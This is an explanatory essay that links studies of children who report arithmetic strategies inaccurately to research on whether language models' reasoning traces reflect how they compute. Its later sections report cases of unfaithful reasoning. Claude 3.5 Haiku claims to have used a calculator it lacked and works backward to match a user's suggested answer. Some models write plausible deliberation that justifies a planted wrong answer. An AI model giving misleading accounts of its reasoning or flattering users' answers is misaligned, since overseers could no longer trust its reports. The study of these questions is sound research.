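Unreported use was concentrated in a short period. On the three trials just before a child in the blocked group first reported the shortcut, the rate of unreported use was 80 per cent. Over all sessions, it was 9 per cent in that group and 3 per cent in the mixed group. Someone who checked a random sample of the children's explanations against their solution times would have found few false ones, and no reason to suspect that most were false during that short period.

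Solution times fell from an average of 12 seconds on the three trials before a child's first unreported use of the shortcut to 2.7 seconds on the trial itself. The classification guarantees part of this drop, because an answer that took more than 4 seconds could not have counted as an unconscious shortcut. But the classification does not guarantee that times would stay the same when the children began to report the shortcut, as they did. This is good evidence that the children had already been using the method they now described.

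The children may have known they were using the shortcut but been unable to describe it, or they may have thought the experimenter would disapprove of skipping the sums. *Unconscious Insights*, Siegler's later summary, rejects the first explanation because the same children described the shortcut a few trials later. Siegler and Araya use the same argument against the second explanation, but it is weaker there because a child might need a few trials to decide that skipping the sums was allowed. However, when the children returned a week later, having already described the shortcut to the experimenter, most again used it before they reported using it.

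The blocked group had also largely stopped using the shortcut. In the session after the discovery, fewer than 35 per cent of them used it on any of the first four trials, but by the last trial more than 90 per cent were using it again. Children doing addition also go back to older methods after finding better ones, but here almost the whole group did so at once, after a week's break.

Use of the shortcut depended strongly on the kind of practice. In session 6, the blocked group used it on 69 per cent of inversion problems and the mixed group on 25 per cent. A week later, when both groups received the even mixture, the figures were 34 and 32 per cent. The blocked group therefore used the shortcut more when every problem allowed it, but did not become permanently more inclined to use it. On the new problems in the final session, the blocked group used the shortcut on 65 per cent of problems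 where it worked and 66 per cent of problems where it gave wrong answers, compared with 38 and 28 per cent in the mixed group.

The study was small, and the most striking figures come from the blocked group, about fifteen children of one age working on one kind of problem. Other research suggests that the lag between knowing and telling also occurs on problems other than inversion. Siegler and Araya cite a 1986 study by Church and Goldin-Meadow, in which an experimenter poured water from an ordinary glass into a taller, thinner one. Five-year-olds typically said that the thin glass held more and moved their hands vertically to show its height. Some also indicated its width with gestures but did not mention it, and these children were more likely to learn from instruction. However, gestures are harder to interpret than a solution time of under 3 seconds.

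### Five behaviours from two strategies

To reproduce these results, Siegler and Araya extended SCADS, the earlier simulation of how children discover ways of adding. The new simulation, SCADS*, starts out able to add and subtract, and it can answer N − N very quickly. Its behaviour falls into the same five categories as the children's, but it has only two strategies, computation and the shortcut. The other behaviours arise when the shortcut interrupts computation or goes unreported.

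On 18 + 16 − 16, the simulation attends to the numbers from left to right. As in SCADS, practice frees resources, which the simulation can now use to consider another strategy partway through a problem. More resources become free as it nears the end, so the first interruptions come late, when it has already added 18 and 16 and its attention reaches the last 16. It then chooses a strategy again. If it chooses the shortcut, it subtracts 16 from 16, adds the resulting zero to 18 and answers. An observer would see it add the first two numbers and answer without subtracting the third, a pattern called negation.

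The simulation times the new strategy from the moment of the interruption. If the addition took 6 seconds and the remaining steps took 3, it records a solution time of 3 seconds for the shortcut. Because that looks fast next to computation, the simulation chooses the shortcut more often. Each success also makes the shortcut easier to trigger wherever attention was at the time, and this effect gradually spreads to the numbers further left. The next interruptions therefore come while the simulation is still adding 18 and 16, which produces the computation/shortcut pattern. Eventually the simulation compares the last two numbers before doing any arithmetic and gives the answer, 18, immediately.

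The simulation also has to learn when the shortcut applies. It records many features of each problem, including irrelevant ones such as text colour, and compares how often a strategy does unusually well with and without each feature. After enough trials, it starts to take into account whether the last two numbers are equal. Between sessions, strong strategies lose some strength and weak ones gain some, so the simulation, like the children, goes back to computation at the start of a new session.

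If children work like this, they were using the shortcut during slow trials classed as negation, before Siegler and Stern's rules could detect it. Siegler and Araya ask whether the discovery happens during those trials, when the child first uses the shortcut from the start of a problem, or when the child can report it. An observer with a solution time and an explanation for every trial would still have missed the earliest uses, because the shortcut supplied only the last part of the solution.

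### When a strategy becomes reportable

In Siegler's description, the simulation can report a strategy when the number of times it has used the strategy, n, multiplied by the strategy's mean duration, t, exceeds a threshold, θ:

n × t > θ.

The product is the total time the simulation has spent on the strategy so far. Suppose the threshold is 10 seconds. Computation takes 12 seconds, so the simulation can report it from the first use. The shortcut takes 2.7 seconds, so the total is 8.1 seconds after three uses and passes the threshold at 10.8 seconds after four. The simulation therefore uses the shortcut three times while reporting something else, and reports it correctly on the fourth. A strategy that took half a second would remain unreported for twenty uses. Halving a strategy's duration roughly doubles the number of times the simulation uses it before being able to report it.

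The version in Siegler and Araya's chapter instead multiplies the number of uses by the duration of the slowest single operation, so a strategy made up of many quick operations could take a long time and still go unreported. It also varies the threshold at random from trial to trial, so a correct report on one trial would not guarantee a correct report on the next. If the threshold varied between 5 and 15 seconds in the example above, the simulation might report the shortcut on its second use, when the total was 5.4 seconds, and fail to report it on its fifth, when the total was 13.5.

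Siegler and Araya ran the simulation fifty times, varying its settings so that each run represented a different child. It reproduced all nine main findings they had set out to explain. In the blocked condition, it used the shortcut without reporting it about 60 per cent of the time on the three trials before its first report, compared with 7 per cent overall. But in 30 per cent of runs it reported the shortcut without any earlier unreported use, as only about one child in ten did. Siegler and Araya suspect they let the threshold fall too low on some trials.

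The reporting rule was included to produce the lag, so the lag is not evidence for the rule. Testing the rule would require comparing shortcuts of different speeds to see whether children report the slower ones after fewer uses.

### The dispute over verbal reports

By then, psychologists had been arguing for two decades about whether people can report how they think. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They cited experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their accounts of themselves did not. In one, people who feared snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed steady. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeat, but their reported fear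 of snakes had not changed. In another experiment, people changed their opinions after writing an essay against their own views, then said they had already held the new opinion a week earlier.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. Their explanations are correct when the plausible cause is the real one. This fits what the German children said during the lag. They said they had added and subtracted, as anyone would expect of someone solving 18 + 16 − 16, instead of saying they had no idea how they had got 18. The theory less easily explains why they changed their account a few trials later, unless the matching numbers had by then become conspicuous enough to suggest a new explanation.

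Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the accuracy of a report depends on what the person was attending to and on when and how the experimenter asks. People can report information that they attended to and still hold in short-term memory. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer, which is how Ericsson and Simon explained the inaccurate reports in earlier studies. They added that someone who says "yes" when asked whether they broke a problem into smaller goals may be guessing, but probably remembers the goals if they can name them immediately and their moves fit them.

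By these standards, Siegler and Stern questioned the children well, since they asked about a particular problem right after the child had solved it. Ericsson and Simon would still expect children to have trouble reporting a strategy that has almost no intermediate steps to remember. They also observe that people's processes become automatic with repetition, which leaves fewer steps to report. In SCADS*, by contrast, a strategy becomes easier to report the more often the simulation uses it. These claims could both be true, since a child who has used the shortcut fifty times may be able to say that the 16s cancel but not what he or she looked at first.

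Asking people to think aloud can change how they think. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students solve four kinds of problem, sometimes silently and sometimes while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and raised it by 20 points when they chose the better of two gambles. It had no reliable effect on anagrams or a test of visual patterns. Ericsson and Simon's theory had suggested that thinking aloud might affect the addition and visual patterns but should not affect the anagrams and gambles, so it was right only about addition and anagrams. When the students solved problems silently and reported their thoughts immediately afterwards, they forgot or invented a substantial amount on every task. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should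 check the validity of reports in each case instead of relying on theory.

Asking people to report their strategies may also affect which strategies they use later. *First- and second-order reactivity to verbal protocols* describes a study of ninety-nine 14-year-olds who answered six questions on two occasions a week apart. Some wrote down their answers and explanations, while others gave spoken reports during and after each problem. The two groups used different mixes of strategies in the first session, and their choices also changed differently by the second. In *Telling stories*, Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) warned that the experimenter's instructions can change what adults say about how they do arithmetic.

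Studies of children doing simple arithmetic have been more favourable to self-reports. Katherine Robinson concluded in 2001 that children's reports of how they subtract are generally accurate. *Standardized Assessment of Strategy Use and Working Memory in Early Mental Arithmetic* (2008) compared 59 second and third graders' accounts of how they had solved simple additions with an observer's records. The two agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.948, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, an observer can confirm finger counting much more easily than silent recall. Solution times help to check reports of silent strategies. In *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, the explanations of 106 Dutch children largely fitted the known patterns of speed, errors and strategy choice.

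This record is compatible with the lag that Siegler and Stern found. Even in the blocked group, children used the unconscious shortcut on only 9 per cent of trials, so a study that averaged the same children's results over sessions could reasonably have judged their reports accurate. But that average accuracy would not have described the trials on which a child was beginning to use a new strategy.

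### From a child's report to a reasoning trace

A language model that recalls an answer but writes out a calculation resembles a child who says 18 in under 3 seconds and claims to have added and subtracted. How much studies of children can help us understand models depends on several premises, some of which hold better for children than for models.

The solver must have at least two strategies that lead to the same answer. The second graders did, and Siegler and Stern could watch them switch from one to the other. Experiments with children cannot show whether models also have more than one such strategy.

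The solver must also be able to report one strategy when a different one produced the answer. Models sometimes meet this condition, as when a model says it added two numbers by carrying but computed the sum another way internally. That case resembles the children's because the explanation comes after the answer. The experimenter asked for an explanation only after the child had said 18, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A reasoning trace, however, comes before the answer, and the model takes it as input while continuing. A model that writes 18 + 16 = 34 may then use the 34 to get its answer, even if it could have produced 18 without that calculation.

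In this respect a trace is closer to thinking aloud, so the experiment by Russo and colleagues is a better guide than the one by Siegler and Stern. In the Russo experiment, talking changed how well the students did. Writing can affect a model much more, because a long computation has to pass through the text. But the two kinds of account are sometimes hard to tell apart. Suppose someone stops a model after the first line of its working, makes it answer at once, and gets 18, the same answer it gives at the end. The earliest point in a trace where stopping the model produces its final answer is called the commitment point. The working after that point comes before the written answer, but it may influence that answer no more than the child's explanation influenced the child's.

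Siegler and Stern also needed evidence of the strategy that did not come from the child's account, and they got it from the solution time. The child's false claim was detectable because making it did not slow the answer down. A model runs every token through the same stack of layers, so producing "18" takes about as long whether the model recalled it or worked it out within that pass. The total time depends mostly on how many tokens the model writes. If it recalls 18 and then writes four lines of arithmetic, it takes as long as a model that needed those four lines. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network for signs of whether the model recalled the answer or computed it.

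The children also came to report their behaviour accurately, usually within a few trials, because they were learning as they went. Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, so solving more problems makes no lasting change to how the model describes its shortcut. A mismatch could persist until the developer trains it again. Siegler and Stern's finding that false reports cluster around a discovery may apply to a model in training, but it does not predict where false traces will occur in a finished one.

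Fast strategies are the most likely to go unreported in both SCADS* and transformers, but for different reasons. SCADS* cannot report a strategy until the simulation has spent enough time on it. A transformer never needs to write down a computation short enough to fit between two tokens, however often it has performed it. The threshold rule therefore cannot be used to estimate how many times a model will use a shortcut before mentioning it.

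The largest difference between the children's explanations and a model's trace may be what shapes them. Siegler and Stern asked the children for explanations to learn what they had done, and the design did not depend on their giving any particular answer. Developers, however, can reward a model for the trace itself, for instance by having a grader judge whether the working looks sound. A model trained this way can earn the reward by writing standard working for 18 + 16 − 16, whether or not it used that working to get 18.

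## Whether language models run several strategies side by side

When a German second grader answered 18 + 16 − 16, the solution time usually showed whether the child had done the arithmetic or skipped it. A language model could mix strategies in more complicated ways, because it can carry out several computations at once between two tokens and it writes its working before the answer. There is good evidence that models combine several computations in a single pass through their layers. The evidence that they normally work out some answers in writing and recall others is weaker, because the most direct experiment relied on memories that the researchers had planted.

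### Four kinds of mixing

A model might choose its strategy based on the input, carrying digits for 367 + 485 but recalling the answer to 25 + 75. Its strategy might vary between samples, so that it carries digits on one attempt at 25 + 75 and recalls the answer on the next. It might combine two computations in one pass, with recall and the written working both raising the probability of 100. Or it might switch partway through a trace, relying on its first line of working and then recalling the answer while it writes the rest.

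All four kinds of mixing can produce the same average. Suppose an experimenter changes one number in the working for a small sum, makes the model answer immediately, and records p, the probability of the answer that the changed number implies. p is close to 1 if the answer depends on the written step and close to 0 if the model recalls the answer. An average p of 0.5 could come from any kind of mixing, so the experimenter has to test several sums, several traces of each sum, and several lines of each trace to see where p varies.

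| Kind of mixing | Pattern in p | Where p varies |
|---|---|---|
| Different strategies for different inputs | Near 1 on half the sums, near 0 on the rest | Between sums |
| Different strategies on repeated samples | Near 1 in half the traces of each sum, near 0 in the rest | Between traces of one sum |
| A switch partway through a trace | Near 1 for early lines, near 0 for later ones | Between lines of one trace |
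| Two computations combined in one pass | Near 0.5 everywhere | Nowhere |

If the answer follows the changed number half the time on average, the variance of that outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This variance has four parts: the variance in p between sums, between traces of one sum, and between lines of one trace, plus the average of p(1 − p). The last part is the uncertainty that remains at one point in one trace. It arises within a single pass, because a transformer computes the same probabilities each time it is given the same text, and chance enters only when it draws a token. In a real model, the 0.25 would probably be spread over several of these parts, and their sizes would show how much of each kind of mixing there was.

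One weakness of the test is that a changed number may prompt the model to recompute the step, as may have happened in Jia and Mu's experiment. Another is that a line that only restates the question will have a p near 0 whatever the strategy, so the experimenter must compare lines with similar functions. Finally, p can be close to 0 or 1 even when two computations are running, if one has much more influence, and finding the weaker one requires looking inside the network.

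A model can mix strategies across repeated samples without any of them being a shortcut. The benchmark in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) contains problems with several written solutions each. For example, a solution can add 3, 8, 5 and 2 from the left (11, 16, 18), from the right (7, 15, 18) or in pairs (11 and 7, then 18). All three strategies are legible, so a monitor could follow any of them. The benchmark draws the strategies at random and labels them, which makes it useful for testing methods that sort traces by strategy. It doesn't show how often a model varies its strategy on its own.

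### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known evidence of parallel computation comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, by training a more interpretable substitute for part of its network. The substitute has 30 million features, many of which are active for a recognisable concept, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another in producing the answer. They then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to check that its output changed as they expected from the graph.

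For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits. In that path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They drew a new graph for this longer conversation and found the same two paths leading to 95. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different ways the model acquired the two abilities. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas the circuits that do the adding emerged during training without anyone describing them.

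The paths for size and last digit are parallel steps of one strategy for adding, because neither can produce 95 alone. That strategy differs from the schoolbook method. The prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" gives a better example of rival computations. The model reached Austin partly in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, and partly through a parallel shortcut. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, so the two-step path had enough influence to decide the answer.

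These cases show that such mixtures exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

### Making hidden computations disagree

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) describe three ways a language model could retrieve a fact from a list. A model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. It could find the answer by position, since Tim is fourth in the list. It could look for the clause that contains Tim's name, which they call the lexical mechanism. Or it could use a pointer to the word "tea" itself, which they call the reflexive mechanism. All three lead to the same answer here, which makes them hard to tell apart, so the researchers designed inputs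 on which they would disagree.

The experimenters then gave the model a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the model's internal state at the end of this question into its run on the original text. If the copied state mainly encodes Ann's position as second in the list, the model should answer "jam". If it encodes Ann's name, the answer should be "ale", and if it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the copied state has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

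Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three mechanisms in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. In lists of twenty groups, position alone controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour, and the other mechanisms mattered more. A formula combining all three predicted next-word probabilities with 95 per cent agreement. The models therefore combined mechanisms in a single pass, and the weight of each depended on the input.

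None of these mechanisms appears in the model's written output. The experiment shows that a model can mix hidden computations, but monitoring its reasoning also requires knowing whether it mixes hidden computations with written ones.

### Many small rules for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had earlier found an even more fragmented process in four open-weight models (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024). When Llama-3-8B completes "226 − 68 =", one neuron that responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 raises the probability of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to the size of one of the numbers, to a remainder or to a pattern of digits. Each adds a little to the probability of certain answers, and 158 gets the largest total.

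About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers could match 91 per cent of the most important neurons to simple rules. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of sums.

A model trained differently can come closer to the schoolbook method. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained a single-layer transformer only on arithmetic. For addition, the model used separate attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) to add the digits in a column and to handle the carry. Each head used only three neighbouring digits, which is not enough when a carry runs through several columns.

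The format of the numbers may explain part of the difference. The small transformer received each digit as a separate token, so it could line up columns. Llama-3 receives every whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so it has no written columns to line up. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats it as an open question how far models rely on heuristics rather than structured, digit-by-digit processes.

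### Whether one circuit serves every input

Nikankin and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do a task largely without the rest. The usual methods measure how much each connection matters on each example, average the results and return one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) object in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that this procedure assumes the model processes every example in the same way. Suppes and Groen's equation for first graders' solution times relied on a similar assumption.

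Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box to see what averaging can hide. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 means it contributes nothing. The circuit found from addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes, so the two tasks needed different circuits. But a circuit found from an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. It seemed to explain the whole set well, although 15 per cent of its connections came only from the addition circuit and 55 per cent only from the box circuit.

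Rai and colleagues then looked for hidden mixtures of mechanisms within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task that differed in wording, complexity or subject, found a circuit for each variant, and tested whether it worked on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions and 86 had circuits that worked in only one. A one-way result is ambiguous because one mechanism may include the other. The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms. None of these seven involved arithmetic, but they tested only five arithmetic pairs, all in one model.

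Language models also seem to use much of the same mechanism when the format of an arithmetic problem changes. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Accuracy varied greatly with the format. Llama-3-8B got 75 per cent of multiplications right in symbols, 97 per cent in code and 65 per cent in words. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats, and disabling these shared neurons badly impaired the arithmetic in each.

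The researchers then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication, whereas copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues concluded that the model uses one circuit for all three formats and that the circuit sometimes ends up in the wrong state.

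The copying experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than the percentages suggest. The copied neurons are in the later layers, where the model is already assembling its answer, so the experimenters may have transferred the answer itself. The shared neurons also didn't always do the same job. On average, only 31 per cent of them matched exactly the same set of rules in all three formats, though for most of them the sets overlapped substantially.

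Both studies are evidence against the idea that models use a new strategy whenever the form of a sum changes. But they covered only answers that the models gave immediately, so neither could compare recall with written working.

### Where a model gets the words in its trace

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined Llama-2 7B as it wrote out its reasoning on puzzles about imaginary creatures. A puzzle might state that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, then ask whether Max is bright. Because the words were invented, the model could not recall the answer. At each step, the researchers identified the attention heads that supplied the next word and traced where those heads got it.

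Several attention heads supplied the same word at once. Some took it from the question, some from the reasoning already written, and some from worked examples earlier in the prompt. The balance among these sources changed from step to step. Steps that combined two facts, such as concluding that Max is a tumpus, drew on the model's earlier written steps.

Dutta and colleagues concluded that the parallel pathways carry out different algorithms, but their evidence more directly shows that the model has several sources for the same word. An attention head that copies "tumpus" from the question and one that copies it from the trace may be doing the same operation, one as a backup for the other. Even so, the finding makes it harder to divide answers into those that come from the trace and those that don't. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes such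 reasoning as a combination of written steps, parallel shortcuts and occasional rationalisation after the fact.

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's written working matched its computation, and another in which it did not. In the first, the problem required the square root of 0.64, and the researchers' graph of the model's computation showed it finding the square root of 64. In the second, the problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. It seems to have guessed, although the method could have missed some of the computation.

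In a third problem, the model again needed the cosine of 23,423, this time to multiply by 5, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine. The graph showed that it had divided 4 by 5 to find a value that would lead to the user's answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 or division by 5, the model moved away from 0.8.

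They also varied the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model always wrote working that ended at the suggested answer. In the square-root problem, it always computed the root of 64 as 8 and gave the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. The same model therefore produced both faithful and unfaithful traces, depending on the problem. The researchers already had a good idea of what they would find when they chose these problems, and their method could not explain why the model used the suggested answer.

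### Setting the trace against a planted memory

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a much larger study to try to measure how much reasoning and recall influence a model's answers. They tested eleven open-weight reasoning models on multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics, keeping only questions that a model had answered correctly. They then tried to change the answer in three ways.

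To interfere with the reasoning, they added a misleading cue to the model's own trace, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", and had the model answer from the altered trace. To interfere with recall, they trained the model to answer each question directly, without reasoning, with the wrong answer it already rated most likely. Finally, they combined the two methods by adding cues to the traces of models trained this way. The cue suggested either the wrong answer the model had been trained to give or a different wrong answer.

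When the altered models had to answer without reasoning, they gave the planted answer to between 87.5 and 97.5 per cent of questions, depending on the subject. Their accuracy on subjects outside the training hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues ran a further test on 400 questions without multiple-choice options. They report the exact percentages of questions on which the model gave the wrong answer they were aiming for.

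| Model | Cue only | Planted memory only | Both, same answer | Both, different answers: followed cue | Both, different answers: followed memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.3 | 32.0 | 65.2 | 45.8 | 18.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 29.2 | 77.2 | 12.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi4-mini | 35.2 | 9.5 | 43.1 | 34.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9 | 14.5 | 34.0 | 27.7 | 9.3 |

The cue and the planted memory each changed answers on their own in every model. When both pointed to the same answer, they succeeded more often than either did alone. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model becomes more confident when reasoning and memory agree, but the rate would rise even if the two interventions acted independently. If the cue alone changes a share c of answers and the planted memory alone changes a share m, independent effects would together change a share 1 − (1 − c)(1 − m). This formula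 predicts 70, 75, 41 and 30 per cent for the four models, close to the observed 65, 77, 43 and 34.

The results are harder to explain when the cue and the planted memory point to different answers. In R1-Qwen-7B, adding such a cue raised the share of planted answers from 29 to 55 per cent, possibly because the model wrote a fresh trace in the test of the planted memory alone but received an existing trace in the combined test. Working through the question again may have helped it to resist the planted answer.

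Whether the planted memory or the cue won also depended on the questions. In the same model, the planted memory beat the cue by 55 per cent to 12 on the open questions. Wang and colleagues report that the cue won by 76 per cent to 6 in a training experiment on mathematics and logic.

### Differences between subjects and models

Both interventions worked less often on mathematics and logic than on other subjects, and less often in larger models. They worked more often in distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's traces, than in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The distilled models also came from different families than the others, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

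Distilled models were also more likely to write a trace that supported the planted answer. R1-Qwen-7B originally answered, correctly, that the Krebs cycle takes place in the mitochondrial matrix. After the researchers planted "intermembrane space", the model wrote several paragraphs of apparent deliberation, including a promise to double-check, and concluded that the cycle takes place there. A reader could not tell from this trace that the researchers had fixed the answer in advance.

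Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning dominates in larger models, in mathematics and after reinforcement learning, but their measure of reasoning is hard to interpret. They count a successful cue as evidence that reasoning influences answers, because changing the trace changed the answer. When they compare models, however, they count a failed cue as evidence of strong reasoning, because the model stuck to its original argument. A failed cue could equally mean that the model ignored its trace and recalled the answer. The cue is also an appeal to authority rather than a step in an argument, so a model could dismiss it and still depend on every calculation it had written.

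### Attention heads and the course of a trace

Wang and colleagues tested how well the activity of each attention head predicted whether an intervention would succeed, to find where in the model one strategy prevails over another. The most predictive heads were in layers 12 to 16 of R1-Llama-8B, layers 15 to 20 of R1-Qwen-7B, and layers 12 to 18 of Phi4-mini.

They then tested whether the heads in R1-Llama-8B controlled the answer. On questions where the model had given the planted answer, they replaced the activity of the top 5 per cent of heads with activity from the unaltered model. This restored the original answer in 87.2 per cent of cases, compared with 5.3 per cent for randomly chosen heads. Copying activity in the opposite direction produced the planted answer in 89.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2.1 per cent for random heads.

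Wang and colleagues describe these heads as controlling the competition between reasoning and retrieval. The result fits that description, but it would also occur if the heads only carried the planted answer. The two versions of the model differ only in the training that planted the answer, so any heads that carry the effects of that training would pass this test. To show that the heads control which strategy the model uses, researchers would need to find that they also affect answers the model learned through ordinary training.

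The researchers also stopped the model after each step of the trace and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. When the final answer came from reasoning, the model favoured the planted answer at first and gradually came to favour the correct one, whereas it favoured the planted answer throughout when the final answer came from memory. The first pattern is evidence of a change partway through a trace, although the change looks more gradual than sudden.

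### What a planted memory can show

Wang and colleagues infer from the success of both interventions that models use reasoning and retrieval together when they answer. But their experiment shows only that a model can answer from memory after being trained to, not that it did so before. Eight rounds of training on a wrong answer may create a much stronger association than any the model formed in its original training.

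One check in the study suggests that natural recall was weak. Before planting, a model that had to answer questions from other subjects without reasoning got 26.1 per cent right, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. With reasoning, it got 71.3 per cent right. Either the model could recall few of these answers, or the test failed to bring out what it could recall. Either way, the figures do not show that recall contributed to the model's ordinary answers.

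The experiment gives good evidence that written reasoning can affect a model's answer. Models with planted memories nearly always gave the planted answer when they had to reply at once. When they could reason first, they gave it on at most 32 per cent of the open questions. The two sets of questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that writing often led the models away from an answer they would otherwise have given.

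To show that recall normally competes with reasoning, researchers would need to study memories they had not planted. They could look for questions that an unaltered model reliably gets wrong when it answers immediately but right when it reasons first, then weaken either recall or reasoning and see which answer the model gives. Such competition does occur, since Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that nobody had planted. But they found it in a single prompt, and both routes ran inside the network without any written steps.

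### Whether the model chooses anything

If the account by Nikankin and colleagues is right, the idea of a strategy mix may be misleading. In their account, hundreds of neurons each slightly raise the probability of the correct answer, and the model never selects one procedure and rejects another. It would then make no sense to ask on what share of subtractions the model used a given heuristic, because it used many heuristics on every one.

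Siegler and Araya's simulation, SCADS*, is a partial reply because it produced five kinds of behaviour from two strategies. Sorting the children's answers into five categories was useful even if the answers did not come from five separate mechanisms. Researchers can likewise sort a model's answers by how much they depend on the written steps without claiming that each category has its own circuit.

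The reply justifies the sorting, but it doesn't establish that models choose between strategies. SCADS* picks a strategy at definite moments, with probabilities that depend on past results, and nothing in the arithmetic neurons corresponds to that. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' findings suggest that choosing and blending may differ only in degree. The models they studied always combined the same mechanisms, but at the ends of a list one mechanism had enough weight to decide the answer alone.

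Where the weights are more even, a written step can contribute to an answer even if changing the step would usually leave the answer the same. A transformer gives each possible answer a score and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose that, for 25 + 75, recall adds 4 to the score for the answer 100 and the written working adds another 2. An experimenter changes the carried 1 to a 2, so the working adds its 2 to the score for 110 instead. If all other answers are negligible, the probability of 100 is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or 88 per cent. The model will usually still answer 100, and the experimenter may conclude that it ignored its working, even though the working supplied a third of the original score for 100.

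## Whether the strategy depends on the input

Language models are more likely to follow a corrupted line of working to a wrong answer when the question is hard for them. On easy questions they usually reach the right answer anyway. This would make sense if models recall easy answers, or compute them within a single pass, and rely on their written steps for hard ones. Children do something similar when they recall 2 + 2 but count for 4 + 3. But a model can also get past a corrupted line by redoing the calculation in writing, in which case it is still relying on its written steps.

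The most direct evidence comes from three sets of experiments. Jia and Mu corrupted a step and counted how often the model then gave a wrong answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early in a trace they could predict the final answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted sentences one at a time and checked whether the answer changed. All three found large differences between tasks, but their results seem to conflict on the effects of training a model to reason.

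### Corrupting a step in easy and hard questions

Gemma-2-9B followed only 3.9 per cent of the errors that Jia and Mu inserted into solutions to word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They ran the same test on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and on BIG-Bench Hard, which has difficult reasoning tasks. They placed the error a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through a correct solution.

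The table shows the percentage of continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer. The model's ordinary accuracy on each benchmark is in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

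Gemma and Llama followed errors more often where their ordinary accuracy was lower. On every benchmark, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed more errors, so the rate seems to depend on how hard a question is for the particular model. The pattern was much weaker in the third model, which learned to reason at length from a stronger model's traces and followed few errors on any benchmark.

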